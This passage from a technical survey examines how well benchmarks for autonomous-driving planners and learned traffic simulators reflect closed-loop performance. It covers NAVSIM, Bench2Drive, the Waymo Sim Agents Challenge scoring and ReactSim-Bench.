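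Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's fall to its caution, which they say earns points for safety in NAVSIM but penalties for slow driving in Bench2Drive. The figures do not support this well. Their Driving Scores follow Bench2Drive's rules, which omit the slow-driving penalty, and SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two planners that overtook it. Chance may explain part of the fall, since Wang and colleagues estimate that one model's score varies by about 5 points between CARLA runs, but SafeDrive trails the two planners by 7 and 9 points.

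They also correlated each part of the PDM Score with the Driving Score. Ego progress predicted the closed-loop result best, with a correlation of 0.83, while the collision measure NC reached only 0.45. Collisions still matter, but seven of the eight planners have NC scores between 97.8 and 98.6, too close together to rank them. Without the eighth, SafeDrive, the correlation for NC rises to about 0.67.

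Eight planners are also too few to estimate the rank correlation precisely. A rough 95% interval for a correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists three more planners with both scores, and adding them lowers the correlation to 0.63. However, Wang and colleagues tried to check that each planner was set up the same way on both benchmarks, and the survey does not. One of the three, EvaDrive, has a PDM Score of 94.9, slightly above the human driver's 94.8, but a Driving Score of only 64.96. It scores 6 points higher than Hydra-NeXt on NAVSIM but 9 points lower on Bench2Drive.

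The survey also notes that many developers now use the PDM Score as a training reward. Planners trained that way can learn to raise the score without driving better, so the relationship between the two benchmarks may weaken as the practice spreads.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, ran their own closed-loop tests instead of collecting published ones. They made 82 versions of one CARLA planner, TransFuser, by changing its network, sensors and training time, and drove them along 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. The PDM Score predicted these versions' Driving Scores less well than it had predicted nuPlan's closed-loop scores. The best established measure had a correlation of 0.61 with the Driving Scores, compared with 0.69 for their own measure, which gives more weight to errors made when the planner is uncertain.

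Bench2Drive also has limitations. Its controller did much of UniAD's steering in the tests by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, and most of its dangerous events are scripted. When NAVSIM and Bench2Drive results differ, the NAVSIM result is therefore not necessarily wrong.

### Failing a turn with no traffic involved

The lack of reacting traffic is only one difference between NAVSIM and a closed-loop drive, and perhaps not the most important. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) collects 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recordings. Four of the planners it tests had a full set of NAVSIM scores, and they made an acceptable plan for 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns. In closed loop, the same planners completed only 9–68% of the collected turns, depending on the planner and the simulator. Collisions with other vehicles that were the planner's fault caused only about a tenth of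 the failures. Most often the car left the road or hit something beside it.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the cause by altering individual turns. Rotating the car by 4° as it entered the junction made three planners fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. Moving it sideways by 5 cm made almost no difference. Correcting each plan for the car's heading error made 36 of 71 failed turns succeed, while the same correction in a random direction made three succeed. The planners could plan a turn from where a human driver would be, but corrected too little once their own driving had put them slightly off course.

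Replayed traffic is enough to expose this weakness if the planner has to continue from wherever its own errors leave it. *Driving on Memory* reports a similar pattern on 14 NAVSIM scenes rerun in the RealEngine simulator. DrivoR's lead over two planners without cameras grew substantially in closed-loop testing, although the drives were not longer and the traffic still did not react. However, *Lao Siji* (2026) compares six planners and ranks DrivoR first on the PDM Score but no better than third on any closed-loop benchmark.

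### When a non-reactive test is enough

Testing a single plan against replayed traffic is a good way to find planners that misread the road, steer off it or drive into something within four seconds. The test uses real images and gives the same result every time. Three training runs of TransFuser differed by only about half a point, so a ten-point gap between two planners is a real difference on this test. Among Wang's eight planners, every pair more than three points apart on NAVSIM kept its order on Bench2Drive. EvaDrive does not fit that pattern, so a large gap is good evidence of better driving but not proof, and a gap of one or two points near the top of the ranking is very weak evidence.

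NAVSIM's test is not enough when the outcome depends on what another driver does next. In the merging example, the driver who takes 2.5 s to react comes closest to the ego vehicle after 5 s, when NAVSIM has already stopped scoring. A human who wants to join a dense queue edges forward, watches whether the next driver slows, and then goes or waits. A planner that must commit to a four-second trajectory in advance cannot do this, and a replayed driver would not make room. The IDM cars in version 2 would brake once the ego vehicle was in their lane, which rewards planners for pushing in.

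The nuPlan results with SMART cars fit this division. The leading planners stayed ahead in ordinary scenes, but several scores fell sharply in dense lane changes. A team choosing between planners for motorway merging or crowded junctions therefore also needs a reactive test. NAVSIM's developers recommend running CARLA alongside it, and the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* advises checking any strong claim on both real recordings and a reactive closed-loop benchmark.

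## The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge: scoring traffic for realism

The two attempts to add learned drivers to nuPlan produced conflicting results, so testers need a way to judge the simulated traffic itself. The best-known method is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition that Waymo ran each year from 2023 to 2025. It grades simulated road users by how closely they match recorded ones.

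### Many possible futures, one recording

A driver who sees a light turn yellow may realistically stop or carry on, but the recording contains only one of these choices. Average displacement error therefore penalises simulated drivers for making the other choice, as it does planners. A low collision rate is also weak evidence of realism, because cars that never move don't collide with each other.

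*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert et al., 2023) defines realistic traffic as traffic with the same spread of behaviour as human traffic. That spread cannot be observed directly because each real scene happened only once. The method instead simulates each scene many times and calculates how probable the recorded outcome is, given the simulated ones. If the simulated driver stops in every run but the real driver carried on, the recording gets a probability near zero. A simulator that produces both outcomes gives a reasonable probability to either.

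### The rules

Entrants receive one second of recorded traffic, along with the map and the traffic lights, and must simulate the next eight seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. They do this 32 times for each of about 44,900 test scenes. Their model moves up to 128 road users per scene, including pedestrians, cyclists and the ego vehicle. Entrants do not simulate road users who appear after the first second.

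The model must receive the updated scene as input at every step. Entrants must keep the part that drives the ego vehicle separate from the part that moves everyone else, and neither part may have advance access to the other's next move. This separation would let a developer put a different planner into the ego vehicle later.

Entrants run the simulations themselves and upload only the resulting positions, so Waymo had to rely on the teams' written reports to check whether entries followed the rules. Several 2023 entries broke them, including MTR+++, which replanned only every two seconds.

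### The realism score

The 2023 score used nine measures. Four describe motion: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration. Three describe interaction: distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and whether the road user collided. The last two are distance to the road edge and whether the road user left the road. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page lists a tenth for 2025, whether a vehicle ran a red light.

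For each road user and each measure, the scoring program pools the values from all 32 rollouts, sorts them into bins, and finds the share in the bin that contains the recorded value. It then averages over the T recorded time steps:

m = exp((1/T) × Σ ln p_t)

Here p_t is the share for the value recorded at step t. The program adds 0.1 to the count in every bin because a bin with no simulated values would otherwise have a probability of zero, which has no logarithm.

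Suppose a recorded car brakes for a queue, slowing from 12 m/s at one moment to 3 m/s at the next. If we measure speed only at these two moments, 32 rollouts give 64 speeds. In simulator A, the car always starts at about 12 m/s, then brakes hard in half the rollouts and gently in the other half. In simulator B, it never brakes. The table also includes 32 copies of the recording.

| Simulator | 0–5 m/s | 5–10 m/s | 10–15 m/s | m |
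|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brakes hard or gently | 16 | 16 | 32 | 0.35 |
| B: never brakes | 0 | 0 | 64 | 0.04 |
| Copies of the recording | 32 | 0 | 32 | 0.50 |

For simulator A, the recorded speeds have probabilities of 32.1/64.3 = 0.50 and 16.1/64.3 = 0.25, and m is the square root of their product. Simulator B matches the first speed almost perfectly but gets a very low score because it never produces the second.

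Even copies of the recording score only 0.50, because pooling the time steps spreads a car's speeds over several bins. Montali and colleagues pooled the steps so that a simulated car need not brake at exactly the recorded moment. As a result, copies of the recordings scored 0.722 on the whole test in 2023, which they treat as the practical maximum. The copies scored 1 on collisions and road departures, which are single yes-or-no outcomes for each rollout.

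The total score is a weighted average of the measures. In 2023, collisions and road departures each counted twice as much as any other measure. Published totals from 2024 and 2025 are consistent with weights of 20% for the motion measures, 45% for the interaction measures and 35% for the map measures.

### Predicting movements as if they were words

Many of the leading entries use the approach of *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which cuts recorded paths into half-second pieces, groups similar ones, and keeps a fixed set as a vocabulary. The version that Hagedorn and colleagues put into nuPlan has 1,024 pieces. One might be seven metres straight ahead, and another three metres with a slight left turn. A drive becomes a sequence of pieces, as a sentence is a sequence of words. *SMART* also divides the road into segments of at most 5 m and matches them to a separate vocabulary.

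A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then predicts each road user's next piece from that road user's earlier pieces, the recent movements of others and the road segments within 50 m. It assigns a probability to every piece in the vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the piece that matches what the real road user did next.

To simulate a scene, the program draws one piece for each road user according to these probabilities, moves them all forward by half a second, and runs the network again. It takes 16 of these steps to simulate eight seconds. If the model gives a car at a junction a 60% chance of starting a left turn, the car turns left in about 19 of the 32 rollouts.

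SMART takes less than 10 milliseconds per step on average. It also works on unfamiliar roads. A version trained only on nuPlan's recordings scored 0.721 on Waymo's recordings in the 2024 test, compared with 0.759 for a version trained on Waymo's.

### How small errors build up

During ordinary training, a model predicts each movement from a correct history, but in a rollout the history consists of its own earlier predictions. If one prediction leaves a car slightly too close to the kerb, the next starts from a position unlike those in the training data.

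Montali and colleagues used Wayformer, a motion-prediction model, as a baseline. It scored 0.575 for realism when it planned twice a second and 0.338 when it planned ten times a second. Planning more often mostly gave the model more chances to compound its own errors, even though the newer information should help a driver.

Wu and colleagues tried to prepare SMART for this by sometimes replacing the correct piece in a training history with a similar one. In *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024) argue that these random errors differ from the ones the model would make itself, and note that adding them did not improve SMART's score on the Waymo test.

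Their alternative, CAT-K, lets the model make its own errors but keeps it close to the recording. At each step it takes the K most probable pieces of motion and chooses the one that ends nearest the recorded position. Suppose the real car turned left, and the model's three most probable pieces are straight on, a wide left turn and a right turn. With K = 3, CAT-K takes the wide left turn, which puts the car slightly off the recorded path through an error the model was likely to make. Training then teaches the model to choose the piece that best returns the car to the path.

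With a random draw, the car might have gone straight on. The piece that best returned it to the recording would then cut across the junction, which no driver would do. A K of 1 has the same weakness, because the most probable piece may belong to a different manoeuvre. A very large K reproduces the recording and leaves no errors to correct.

With CAT-K, a 7-million-parameter version of SMART overtook a 102-million-parameter version and reached the top of the leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to an ego-vehicle planner, where it cut collisions by 25.7% and off-road driving by 33.9%.

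Developers have also used reinforcement learning, which trains on complete rollouts and needs a reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that realism is hard to write down as a reward. *RLFTSim* (2026) avoids this problem by using the realism score itself as the reward, which carries the same risk as training planners on the PDM Score.

TrajTok, which won in 2025, improved the vocabulary of movement pieces. According to *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), TrajTok's designers analysed how well the vocabulary covers real movements, how much of it the model uses, and whether it is symmetrical and robust.

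### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Waymo has changed the scoring several times, so scores are comparable only within a column of this table.

| Traffic | 2023, original | 2023, corrected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTE (2023 winner) | 0.517 | 0.645 | 0.730 | – |
| BehaviorGPT (2024 winner) | – | – | 0.747 | – |
| SMART | – | 0.659 | 0.759 | 0.781 |
| CAT-K | – | – | – | 0.785 |
| TrajTok (2025 winner) | – | – | – | 0.785 |
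| AutoWorld (2026) | – | – | – | 0.787 |
| Copies of the recording | – | 0.722 | 0.833 | – |

The score of MVTE, the model from *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), rose by 0.21 only because the scoring changed. SMART's lead of 0.029 over MVTE on the 2024 scale is a better measure of progress.

Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) presents the newest model in the table. The model uses lidar recordings to predict how occupancy of the space around the ego vehicle will change, then generates the road users' movements from that prediction. It scores 0.7865, against 0.7852 for TrajTok. Three models tuned with reinforcement learning score between 0.7857 and 0.7864. Differences this small are a poor reason to prefer one traffic model over another for testing a planner.

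The remaining gap between simulated and real traffic is harder to establish. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists 0.833 for the recorded traffic and 0.785 for TrajTok, a gap of 0.048. But the 0.833 comes from a 2024 work, and the comparison also uses 2024 scores for other older models. On the 2024 scale, SMART is 0.074 below the recording. The 2025 scoring, used for TrajTok, added red-light violations, which real drivers rarely commit, and SMART's score rose by 0.022. If the recording's score rose by a similar amount, TrajTok would still be about 0.07 behind.

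### Rule-based traffic on the same scale

Hagedorn and colleagues report scores of 0.62 for IDM and 0.76 for SMART on the 2024 test, and cite the difference as evidence that SMART makes nuPlan's traffic more realistic. The weights for the three groups of measures explain the difference.

| Traffic | Motion (20%) | Interaction (45%) | Map (35%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
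| SMART | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The map measures account for 0.105 of the 0.14 difference and interaction for only 0.036, so most of SMART's advantage is in where road users are relative to the edge of the road. This may be because the challenge includes pedestrians, cyclists and cars in car parks, which don't suit a lane-following formula. A tester who wants to know how a car will react to a merge learns much less from the 0.14 difference than its size suggests. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for SUMO, another rule-based simulator, on the same test.

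The 0.76 also belongs to a different version of SMART from the one in nuPlan. Wu and colleagues trained theirs on Waymo's data, whereas the nuPlan version learned from nuPlan data and always takes the most probable piece. The challenge rewards variety between rollouts, and Wayformer scored 11% higher with 32 different rollouts than with 32 copies of its most probable one. The nuPlan version would therefore probably score lower on realism.

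### What the score leaves out

The entrant's model drives the ego vehicle as well as the traffic. If it predicts that the ego vehicle will brake at a junction, the vehicle usually does, because the same model or a closely related one is driving it. A planner under test may do something else, so *ReactSim-Bench* takes the ego vehicle out of the model's control. Montali and colleagues recognised the problem in 2023 and suggested testing entries with planners that the entrants had never had access to.

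Rare events have very little weight. Suppose that one recorded road user in 1,000 crashes, and that each scene contains one road user. A simulator in which nobody ever crashes gives a probability of 1 to the recorded outcome in 999 scenes and about 0 in the other, an average of 0.999. A simulator with exactly the human crash rate averages

0.999 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.998

The crash-free simulator scores slightly higher, although it is less realistic, because the final score averages probabilities over scenes instead of log probabilities. The score still penalises a model that crashes far too often. If a road user who did not crash in reality crashes in three of 32 rollouts, the collision measure for that road user falls to about 0.91.

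In response to this incentive, MTR+++ searched for combinations of paths without collisions, and another 2023 entry, CAD, sampled a new future whenever road users collided. Montali and colleagues object that real drivers are sometimes distracted and that a bad planner should crash in some situations. Discarding collisions can also remove crashes that the ego vehicle caused, which makes the planner look safer than it is.

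The ban on newcomers also removes some dangers from these rollouts, since a child can run out from behind a parked van only if the child was already in the recorded scene. Montali and colleagues say that planners need to learn caution around hidden areas, and they intended to add road users who appear mid-simulation in a later version. Waymo's 2025 rules still leave them out.

The score also covers only some of the road users that entrants simulate. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the official selection favours road users with long recorded tracks, and adds its own measures for all those moving in the scene.

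Finally, a high score does not guarantee competent driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares SMART, fine-tuned in closed loop on 52 days of human driving, with models trained by self-play. SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more and completed its task less often than the self-play models trained with some human data, which scored 0.725. Self-play without human data scored 0.68. Real drivers almost never crash, so SMART's extra collisions are unrealistic, but its more lifelike speeds and distances outweighed them in the total score.

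### Using realistic traffic to train a planner

Developers also use simulated traffic to train planners, and a model that simulates a whole scene well may respond badly to a planner it does not control. Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, tested this on 4,393 scenes from Waymo's dataset. They ran each scene once with the traffic model controlling every road user and once with the ego vehicle repeating its recorded path. They scored the realism of each run both including and excluding the ego vehicle, and counted the model as confused in a scene if either score was more than 0.05 lower in the replay run.

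In one scene, the model TrafficBots predicted that the ego vehicle would drive through a junction. The recorded ego vehicle stopped as the light turned yellow, and the simulated car behind drove into it. A planner trained in such traffic would learn that stopping at yellow lights causes crashes.

| Traffic model | Realism score | Scenes with confusion |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots | 0.662 | 16.7% |
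| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP scored higher than TrafficBots for realism but was confused about twice as often. Schofield and colleagues conclude that the realism score alone is not enough to identify a good training environment. The evidence is limited, since SMART, the most realistic of the three, was also by far the least confused.

Schofield and colleagues attribute SMART's result to its training. SMART was trained on recorded histories, which contained none of its own output, whereas TrafficBots and GUMP were trained in rollouts where they controlled every road user, and came to depend on that control. When the researchers retrained TrafficBots with a random 10% of road users following their recordings, confusion fell from 16.7% to 7.2% of scenes, while the realism score barely changed, at 0.655. By the same reasoning, the closed-loop tuning that raised SMART's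 score could make it more dependent on controlling the ego vehicle. The study did not test a CAT-K model, and CAT-K may limit the effect because it stays close to the recording.

Their results also suggest that the challenge scores the wrong road users for this purpose. TrafficBots' realism score changed by 0.025 on average for the road users that the challenge selects, but by 0.042 for those whose presence affects the ego vehicle's driving.

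The ego vehicle in these tests still repeated the human driver's recorded movements. This is the easiest case for a traffic model, because the real traffic had responded to those same movements. SMART's 0.6% is good evidence that it can share a scene with a car it does not control, but weak evidence of how it would respond to a planner that brakes, turns or merges where the human did not.

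## ReactSim-Bench: does the traffic respond to an unexpected move?

SMART's simulated cars behaved well around an ego vehicle that repeated the human's drive, but a planner sometimes merges where the human waited, or stops where the human carried on. The surrounding cars then have to respond in a way that no recording shows. ReactSim-Bench, published in June 2026, tests how learned traffic responds to 2,636 such moves.

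### What a recording leaves out

A recording shows how other drivers behaved while the human driver made one particular move, but not what they would have done if that driver had acted differently. *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which presents a planner that accounts for its own effect on other drivers, describes data on these alternatives as the main missing piece and says they are not generally available. Developers therefore have to infer the missing responses from the recorded ones.

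Suppose a recording shows a car slowing down as the ego vehicle merges ahead of it. The driver may have been making room, or may have been about to turn into a side street and would have slowed on an empty road. A model that treats every such slowdown as yielding will produce simulated drivers who yield too often. Traffic lights cause a similar problem. When two cars in neighbouring lanes both brake for a red light, a model may learn that one brakes in response to the other.

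Human drivers also distort the data by choosing when to merge. Suppose the driver on the main road eases off to let the merging car in on 100 of 200 approaches to a slip road, and does not on the other 100. Merging drivers can see this, so they go first in 90 of the first 100 cases and only 10 of the others. The recordings then contain 100 merges, and the driver behind slowed down in 90 of them. A model trained on those merges learns that 90% of drivers yield, but when a planner merges without looking, only half of the drivers will already be easing off. Some of the rest would brake once the car was in front of them, but the recordings contain only ten examples of how they would react.

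### Predictions that expect too much cooperation

Many planners use models that predict what other drivers will do given the ego vehicle's planned path, such as the one described in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021). Developers train these models on recorded drives, using the path the human driver actually took as the plan. In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) argue that this makes the models overconfident, because the human's path was partly a reaction to the other drivers, but the model learns to predict those drivers as if they had known the path in advance.

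In their example, two simulated cars approach the same crossing point, each 15 m away. One is driven by a human at 8 m/s, and the other is a robot car travelling at 5 m/s. In ordinary driving, both follow a version of IDM with random variation, and the car due to arrive first has priority. The robot car then accelerates at 5 m/s² to 10 m/s, whatever the human does. It reaches the crossing point after 1.75 s, and the human car would arrive after 1.88 s if it held its speed, so one of them has to give way. Based on the cars' current speeds, the robot car becomes due first only after 0.75 s, when the human car is 9 m from the crossing point.

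Tang and colleagues first estimated what a prediction model would learn by giving most weight to runs of ordinary driving in which the robot car happened to accelerate towards the crossing point. In those runs the human car always yielded, and the cars never collided. When the researchers made the robot car accelerate whatever the human car did, the human car sometimes did not yield, and when it did, it braked much later. A car in ordinary traffic seldom speeds towards a crossing point unless the other driver is already giving way, so selecting runs with that acceleration also selects drivers who yield.

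Tang and colleagues found signs of the same error in Trajectron++, a prediction model, on the nuScenes recordings. They divided the ego vehicle's six-second path into three pieces and measured how much each one helped to predict the other road users' first two seconds. The two later pieces supplied about 40% of the accuracy gained from knowing the path, although they should not have helped at all, because nobody can react to a movement that has not happened yet. When Tang and colleagues blocked the route by which the later path reached the early predictions, the leak disappeared, but on one measure the model's gain over a model without the path fell from 13.4% to 4.8%. Recorded data can therefore favour the model with the error.

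Traffic models that simulate step by step, such as SMART, avoid this leak because they receive only what has already happened. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) uses such a simulation to predict the effects of a changed movement. In its example, one car gets farther than in the original prediction, so another can drive on sooner.

Simulating step by step does not remove the other errors, though. A model can still treat a driver who slowed for a side street as having yielded. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues more generally that adding an action to a model's input does not by itself establish how the world would respond to an action nobody took.

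### How the unrecorded moves were made

Zhang and colleagues, who built ReactSim-Bench, wanted ego paths that differed clearly from the recording, put pressure on nearby road users, were physically possible and led to conflicts that other drivers could reasonably avoid.

ReactSim-Bench uses nuPlan scenes with other vehicles close enough to matter. Diffusion Planner ran 16 times in each scene, without its route information and with more random output, so that it would propose a variety of manoeuvres. A program then discarded paths that stayed too close to the human driver's, left the road, broke the limits of a car's motion, involved little interaction, or ran into stationary or slow vehicles. People checked the remaining paths and kept at most one per scene.

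In 937 of the scenarios, the ego vehicle follows roughly the recorded route but with different timing, for example by speeding up or stopping. In 799 it goes in a different direction, and in 900 it takes a different position across the road, for example by changing lane. Each test gives the traffic model one second of recorded history and then runs for eight more seconds. Zhang and colleagues have released the altered paths, which researchers can combine with nuPlan's scenes.

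When the other road users repeat their recorded movements, 83.46% of the scenarios contain at least one collision with the ego vehicle. In 98.14%, the time to collision falls below half a second, so the traffic has to respond in nearly every scenario. But the ego vehicle's moves come from a planner that learned from human drivers, and the program removed the most reckless ones, so the set probably contains few of the very odd manoeuvres that a faulty planner might make.

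### Collisions with an independent ego vehicle

Zhang and colleagues trained six traffic models on nuPlan recordings and ran each in two ways. In one, the model drove every car, including the ego vehicle, as in the Waymo challenge. In the other, the ego vehicle followed its altered path and the model drove everyone else. The collision columns show the average number of surrounding vehicles per scenario that hit the ego vehicle and were at fault. The error column shows the average distance from the recorded paths when the model drove every car.

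| Traffic model | Error (ADE) | Collisions, model drives all | Collisions, independent ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-K | 0.80 m | 0.0095 | 0.1426 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.0125 | 0.1419 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.0099 | 0.1407 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.0819 | 0.2276 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.2527 | 0.6195 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.0781 | 0.1457 |
| Log replay | – | – | 0.9829 |

All six models collided much less often than replayed traffic did, so they respond to the ego vehicle. But SMART's collisions rose from one in 80 scenarios to about one in seven when it no longer drove the ego vehicle. A model that drives every car can coordinate the other cars' movements with the ego vehicle's.

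However, the comparison changes two things at once. SMART no longer controlled the ego vehicle, and the ego vehicle made moves that Zhang and colleagues had picked because they caused conflict. A third run, in which SMART drove the traffic while the ego vehicle repeated the human's drive, would separate the two effects. Schofield and colleagues ran a similar test on Waymo's recordings, and SMART's realism dropped noticeably in only 0.6% of scenes. They did not count collisions in the same way, but their result suggests that the unfamiliar moves cause more of the increase than the loss of control does.

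In one scenario, the ego vehicle joins a main road from a ramp earlier than the human driver did in the recording, and the car behind has to make room. Under CTG, that car stays close to its recorded path and hits the ego vehicle. Under CAT-K, it slows down, but not enough to avoid a crash, while under TrajTok it brakes in time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because the simulated cars tend to follow the recording even when the ego vehicle does not.

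### Does more realistic traffic react better?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that better realism does not necessarily bring better reactions. CAT-K, which improves on SMART by training on its own mistakes, did better on the realism measures but slightly worse with an independent ego vehicle. The collision rates work out to about 376 collisions for CAT-K and 374 for SMART over 2,636 scenarios. This tiny difference is good evidence that CAT-K's extra training did not improve its reactions here, but not that it made them worse.

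MTR and CTG differ much more. MTR's cars strayed farther from the recordings than CTG's, yet they hit the independent ego vehicle about a quarter as often. But MTR's cars steered more sharply than the benchmark allows in 14.3% of their movements, compared with 2.5% in the recordings. The limit is a turning radius of about 3.3 m, tighter than an ordinary car can manage.

SMART's cars exceeded the acceleration limit of 6 m/s² in 9.7% of their movements, compared with 0.2% in the recordings. Some of these violations probably come from joining half-second pieces of motion. But Zhang and colleagues report collisions and impossible movements separately, so their results do not show how many crashes the simulated cars avoided by braking harder than a real car could.

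The three models that stayed closest to the recordings also had the fewest collisions with the independent ego vehicle, so realism is still a useful guide across all six. It doesn't help much in choosing among those three, whose totals differ by about five collisions.

### How often the traffic replans

A traffic model can plan several steps at a time and carry them out before checking the scene again. In the main tests, each model replanned twice a second. When Zhang and colleagues varied the interval, replanning more than once a second generally reduced collisions and near misses, because the model could respond sooner to the ego vehicle's actual movements. In the merge example, a gap closing at 5 m/s shrinks by 10 m, half its original length, if the car behind replans only every two seconds.

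Replanning too often also lets errors build up, and the best interval differed between models. In the Waymo challenge, the model also drives the ego vehicle, so it has nothing unexpected to react to. Earlier work found that replanning less than once every two seconds made traffic in that challenge more realistic. The challenge has to forbid such slow replanning, while in ReactSim-Bench models that replan slowly usually do worse.

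Even a model that replans frequently gets less warning than a human driver. The shared data that Zhang and colleagues prepared for the traffic models contain each road user's position, heading, speed and size, but not its indicator lights. A simulated driver can therefore detect a lane change only once the ego vehicle starts to move across.

### AutoWorld with outside planners

The ego vehicle in ReactSim-Bench follows its path even if it is about to crash. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested their traffic model, AutoWorld, on nuPlan scenes with planners that can respond, first a rule-based planner and then a learned one. They compared AutoWorld with Nexus, another learned traffic model.

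| Traffic model and planner | Collisions with ego vehicle | Collisions within traffic | Time off road |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoWorld, rule-based planner | 10.5% | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| AutoWorld, learned planner | 13.1% | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| Nexus, rule-based planner | 34.5% | 22.0% | 17.9% |
| Nexus, learned planner | 38.3% | 27.2% | 21.8% |

AutoWorld did much better than Nexus with both outside planners. But its road users spent 5.9% of the time off the road when AutoWorld also drove the ego vehicle, and more than twice as much with either outside planner. Its lead over Nexus on this measure also narrowed. AutoWorld is therefore still sensitive to another planner driving the ego vehicle, although Pourkeshavarz and colleagues describe it as robust.

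The reported collision figures are harder to interpret because they do not separate the planner's mistakes from the traffic's. Both traffic models had more collisions with the learned planner, which may have driven worse. ReactSim-Bench avoids this ambiguity by giving every traffic model the same ego path and counting only collisions that are the other car's fault.

### Traffic that always gives way

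A fixed path makes the comparison fair, but it means that only the other drivers can act to avoid a crash. The ego vehicle cannot stop or pull back from a merge when the car behind is not slowing, as a real driver could, so some of the collisions would not happen with a competent planner. The collision counts are useful for comparing traffic models, but not for predicting how often a planner would crash in that traffic.

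The scoring also favours traffic that gives way. Zhang and colleagues grade collisions, near misses, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and physically possible motion. They do not grade whether a simulated driver responded as a person would or made progress.

A model could do very well on the benchmark by making every car brake at just under 6 m/s² as soon as the test starts and then stay still. Some cars might still crash while braking, but a car doing 15 m/s would stop within about 2.5 s. After that, it could not be at fault in a collision with the ego vehicle, because the rules excuse a stopped car. It also could not add a near miss, because the program counts one only when the surrounding car is catching up with the ego vehicle. More realistically, a model could score well by making every driver yield, and testers who used it would then fail to notice planners that push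 in. nuPlan's rule-based cars have already shown this problem.

### Measuring how often drivers yield

A yielding rate is a more direct measure of the behaviour in question. Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured one in *CausalDrive* for a model that generates video of a drive from the ego vehicle's camera view. The model receives the first image, the ego vehicle's path and a short text about how the other drivers behave. Their benchmark, SocioDrive-Bench, has 20,000 clips. Four-fifths come from nuPlan and the rest from CARLA, which supplies the crashes and dangerous events that recordings of careful drivers lack.

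Yan and colleagues gave the models aggressive ego paths, such as forced cut-ins, and counted how often nearby cars slowed down as they should.

| Traffic | Yielding rate | False-collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0% | 100% |
| Vista, a video model without text control | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| CausalDrive, prompted with "Polite" | 82.0% | 18.0% |

The two rates add up to 100% in every row, so every case without yielding counts as a false collision, which assumes that yielding is always the right response. Yan and colleagues give no rate for human drivers in the same situations, so 82% could be too low or too high. That rate is also for traffic prompted to be polite, so it is better evidence that the model follows its prompt than that its drivers behave like people. CausalDrive generates only the front view, so its video cannot show how a car directly behind the ego vehicle reacts to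 a cut-in.

The labels can give the wrong reason for a car's braking, as with the car that slowed to turn. Yan and colleagues record an aggressive cut-in when the ego vehicle crosses into another lane less than 15 m ahead of a car, and either that car brakes at more than 1.5 m/s² or its time to collision drops suddenly. They label the event as a cut-in that forced the other car to brake, but a driver who was braking for a red light would satisfy the same rule.

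Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReactDrive*, asked people to judge how other road users respond to ego manoeuvres that the recordings do not contain. Participants watched pairs of generated videos with the same ego manoeuvre and chose the one in which the other road users reacted better. They preferred ReactDrive's videos to those of five other video models in 96.0% of 623 comparisons. They also preferred its picture quality in 91.8%, and better pictures may have influenced their judgement of the reactions.

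ReactDrive also receives the ego vehicle's whole future path before it predicts what the other cars will do. Tang and colleagues warned about this kind of input, since the simulated drivers can start to yield before the manoeuvre begins. Viewers might well find such smooth cooperation plausible.

Image-quality scores were a poor guide to how simulated traffic reacts, as realism scores were among the leading traffic models. In an experiment on Waymo's recordings, ReactDrive's developers removed the part that predicts other road users' movements. The standard image-quality score improved slightly, from 23.64 to 23.47 (lower is better), but the share of video frames flagged for a possible collision rose from 0.26% to 0.45%.

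Real drivers vary in how they respond to a cut-in. *Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data* (2021) describes two lane changes, one in which the human driver behind slowed down to let the ego vehicle in and one in which the driver did not. The planner estimated which kind of driver it faced and completed the lane change both times.

A test can include both kinds of driver instead of deciding which response is correct. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) ran its planner 20 times in each nuPlan scenario and varied the other cars from cooperative to uncooperative. In a lane merge, the planner made small moves to test whether neighbouring cars would let it in, then merged successfully. Such runs can show which kinds of driver a planner can handle, but estimating a crash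 rate also requires knowing how common each kind is on real roads.

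## Estimating crashes with simulated human drivers

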